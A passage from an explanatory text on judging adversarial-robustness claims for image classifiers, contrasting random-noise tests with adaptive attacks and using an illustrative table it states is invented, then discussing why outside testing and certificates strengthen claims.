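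The bound applies only to noise drawn in the same way, not to an attacker who searches for failures. Small changes to many pixels add up in a weighted sum if an attacker chooses their directions, but random ones mostly cancel out. With 150,528 weights of equal size, the attacker can shift the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change. If changing the prediction takes a shift 50 times the typical random one, an attacker can easily succeed, but random trials would practically never find a failure.

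An outside group now repeats the tests and adds its own. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 300, in which the attacker succeeds. These numbers are invented.

| Test | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 |
| LST, 400 steps | 290 | 0 |
| LST, 2,000 steps | 295 | 60 |
| Search adapted to the remedy | 295 | 180 |
| Adapted search on a vision transformer | 296 | 270 |

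The random test doesn't show that the remedy works, because the untreated network passes it too. The longer search shows that part of the apparent improvement came from the limit on steps, and the adapted search removes much of the rest. The remedy also helps the transformer only a little.

The group then measures robust accuracy, which is accuracy under small changes that don't alter the label people give. The treated ResNet-50 scores 28%, compared with 40% before treatment. The original claim was false, but the results support a narrower one. On this ResNet-50, the remedy reduces the success rate of the best known search from 98% to 60% and lowers robust accuracy by 12 points. With 300 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about six points, and a better search could still raise the success rate.

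### Can a finite number of tests be enough?

One objection is that no list of tests can show that a mitigation works against every change to an image, because there are infinitely many possible changes. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one successful attack to refute a claim of robustness.

The objection is correct about claims with no stated limits, but tests can still separate strong claims from weak ones. The nine defences from 2018 all claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. The study that defeated seven of them could not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training below the level claimed for it. Six years later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that later attacks had broken nearly all empirical defences, and they still described adversarial training as the exception.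 Adversarial training fails badly against perturbations outside the norm it was trained for, but its claim about perturbations within that norm has held up.

A test by a mitigation's designers shows only that one attack failed. The claim that the mitigation works against that kind of change is much stronger if outsiders with full access have also failed to break it. Success on changes chosen later gives some reason to expect protection against others. A certificate covers every change in the family it describes, whereas the test by Zargarbashi and colleagues needs less computation but limits errors only on average.

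The evidence a user needs depends on the likely attacker. A mitigation tested on random changes may be enough for a camera that faces ordinary noise. But an attacker trying to fool a face recognition service will search for a weakness and can use any kind of change, so passing even the strongest of these tests would not make it safe to rely on the classifier alone.
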